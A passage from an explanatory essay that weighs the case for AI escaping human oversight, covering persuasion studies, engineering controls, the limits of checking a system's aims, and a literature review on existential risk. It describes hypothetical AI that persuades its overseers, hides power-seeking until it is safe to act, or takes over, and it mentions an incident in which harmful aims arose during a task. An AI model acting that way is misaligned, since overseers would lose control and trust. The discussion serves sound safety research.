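A system could also weaken oversight by changing its overseers' minds. Results from 2026 are mixed. In June, Hackenburg and colleagues reported in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* that AI had out-argued debate champions and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. The donations show that AI can change what people do with their money as well as what they tell researchers.

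In November, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla published *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, an experiment with 3,160 people. A chatbot covertly argued against users' views on an economic policy whenever the topic came up. After eight weeks, opinion had moved by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, compared with 21 points after a single openly persuasive conversation.

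The results are consistent if persuasion depends on concentrated argument. Occasional hints may contain too little argument to persuade, whereas a determined attempt to convince someone can be powerful. This is reassuring for anyone worried about hidden manipulation, because the method that worked was the one people could see.

An AI system that asks for permission to carry out a plan has an obvious reason to argue for it, so open persuasion would be a normal part of its work. The overseer could know that the system was trying to be convincing and still be convinced. A second system that argues the other side may help, as it did in some experiments on AI debate. Neither persuasion study tested experts deciding whether to approve an AI system's actions.

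### Relying on experts

Sceptics have good replies to each premise. Their reply to the first is that people have always depended on knowledge they cannot check. Marchal and colleagues note that nobody has the time or ability to master every subject, so everyone relies on scientists, journalists and other experts. Passengers cannot check a pilot's judgement and patients cannot check a pharmacist's, but societies manage this dependence through licences, track records, second opinions and lawsuits. On this view the first premise is true but harmless, because a society can correct experts even when their individual clients cannot check them.

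These institutions work partly because experts make different mistakes and have different interests. If five independent doctors each misjudge a case 10 percent of the time, all five will be wrong about once in 100,000 cases. Five copies of one AI model may all be wrong on the same 10 percent of cases, because they share a fault. Experts also fear losing their licence or going to prison, and a regulator can hire people who are as able as those it regulates.

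The objection is therefore strongest when several unrelated AI systems check each other and people can observe the results. It is weaker when a few similar models perform most of the work. Marchal and colleagues worry about AI agents doing research faster than people can review it, which would remove the human experts the comparison depends on.

### Knowledge without access

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, deny that greater ability automatically brings greater power, because a system's power depends on what people connect it to. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity, which took decades to change factories because organisations had to reorganise around it. They recommend ordinary engineering controls, which do not require anyone to understand what a system knows. These include giving each system only the permissions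 its task requires, auditing it, and installing circuit breakers that stop it when something looks wrong.

This argument directly challenges the premise that people will hand over power, and those who believe in the threat concede much of it. Carlsmith points out that a power-seeking system would need computers, money, secrecy and often human labour, that a chip factory costs billions of dollars, and that other AI systems would help catch it. He also suggests building narrow systems, such as one that excels at cancer research but cannot hack or manage a business. It would be nearly as useful against cancer as a more general system and much less dangerous.

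However, the controls depend on the system's ability. Carlsmith compares them to hiring a contractor, Bob, who wants money for himself. The employer is safe even though Bob has different aims, because Bob cannot reach the company's bank account. If Bob were a much better hacker, the employer might wrongly believe he couldn't reach it. Narayanan and Kapoor expected AI to do little better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. The donation results are some evidence against this, although giving to charity is not clearly against a donor's interests.

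People also give AI agents access because it is useful. The UK AI Security Institute gave the agents in its July test internet access for that reason, and companies let agents write most of their code. Narayanan and Kapoor have shown that handing over power is a choice. Whether competing companies and governments keep making that choice depends on them rather than on the technology.

### A gap without a harmful aim

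AlphaGo's knowledge of Go exceeded Lee Sedol's, but it had no goals outside the game. Knowing more than people does not in itself give an AI a reason to harm them, so the claim that some errors or aims will be vastly harmful needs separate evidence. Current models provide some evidence against it. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, a post adapted from a document for Anthropic's staff, evhub (2025) judged most large language models of the time to be "pretty well aligned" but remained very worried about future ones.

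People who think the gap threatens human survival reply that an AI's errors can be as harmful as its aims. A shared fault in the software that runs power grids might cause a disaster that no system intended. Carlsmith himself argues that this danger is limited, because a system that does not seek power can do only the harm that its existing power allows and will not resist being stopped. People should usually be able to notice and contain such a failure before it threatens everyone.

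The objection therefore seriously weakens the case for the sudden route, which requires systems to have harmful aims as well as obscure knowledge. Mythos 5's behaviour shows that such aims can arise while a system pursues an ordinary task, but it does not show that they would extend to taking over the world. The objection does not affect the slow route, which could happen even if every system does what its owner asks.

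### Checking without understanding

Two objections concern the first premise. *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* denies that language models represent the world, and describes their output as a random walk through likely words. If that were right, the models would have no knowledge that could escape human oversight. The description is hard to reconcile with the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Claude helped to find.

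The better objection is that people can check a great deal they do not understand, for example by verifying the Riemann proof or measuring a diagnostic network's error rates. The first premise is false wherever they have a reliable check.

Overseers lack such a check for what a system would do if it could seize power. *Giving AIs safe motivations* (Carlsmith, 2025) calls situations where a system could successfully go rogue "dangerous inputs". Nobody can safely give a system a real chance to take over to see whether it would. Developers have to observe it in safe situations and hope that its good behaviour carries over to dangerous ones. They also can't simply ask it, because nobody can guarantee that training has made it report honestly, though the impossibility theorem rules out only certainty. Verification is therefore much better at resolving doubts about a system's results than doubts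 about its aims.

### Whether people would correct the problem

People have sometimes given up or restricted technologies that frightened them. Carlsmith, who argues that the danger is real, mentions that accidents reduced the use of nuclear power in some countries and that people have largely avoided human cloning. He expects serious AI failures to lead to recalls, new laws and perhaps international bans. These responses could prevent a catastrophe even if the other four premises are true.

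Carlsmith also explains how they could fail. AI may improve too quickly for people to learn from early accidents, especially if AI does the research. Cautious companies may lose business to reckless ones if safe systems cost more or do less. A system might behave well for years after its release because seizing power is not yet worth the risk of discovery. He compares the problem to climate change, which remains unsolved although scientists made the first calculations about it in 1896.

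Christiano gives another reason to doubt that companies could slow down in time. In the interview with Patel, he argued that their security is too weak to prevent the theft of a powerful model or the methods for building it. If a company delayed a dangerous system, a rival might then release it. This objection and its reply both concern institutions, so better tools for understanding AI would help only if somebody were willing and able to act on the findings.

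### The charge of speculation

Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) question whether the discussion of existential risk from AI deserves so much attention. They searched two large databases of academic journals, found 233 entries, and narrowed them to 81 peer-reviewed papers on the subject. Many of the papers defined dangerous AI by consciousness or sentience without showing that machines could have either. Others gave seemingly precise probabilities for events that nobody knows how to model. Almost none considered chips, investment, politics or who owns the computers. Bareis and colleagues conclude that the predicted catastrophes are closer to "wishful worries" than to plausible futures that should take priority in policy. They would rather direct attention to present problems, such as the power of large technology companies.

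This criticism concerns the confidence people place in every premise, particularly in the assumption that AI systems will acquire power regardless of material limits. It can be made of Carlsmith's percentages, even though he labels them subjective. The complaint about consciousness does not apply to the argument set out here, because none of its premises mentions consciousness.

The review also covers only part of the debate. Bareis and colleagues searched on 27 September 2024 and included only journal articles in the two databases, which leaves out Bostrom's book, Carlsmith's report and Christiano's essay. They acknowledge that their method does not cover every scientific view. All the papers they reviewed predate the experiments and incidents of 2025 and 2026. A conclusion may still be true even if a paper argues for it badly.

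The complaint that takeover predictions leave out material conditions is fairer. Anyone who predicts that a system will take over within a year should be able to explain which computers it would run on, who could switch them off, and why those people would fail to do so.
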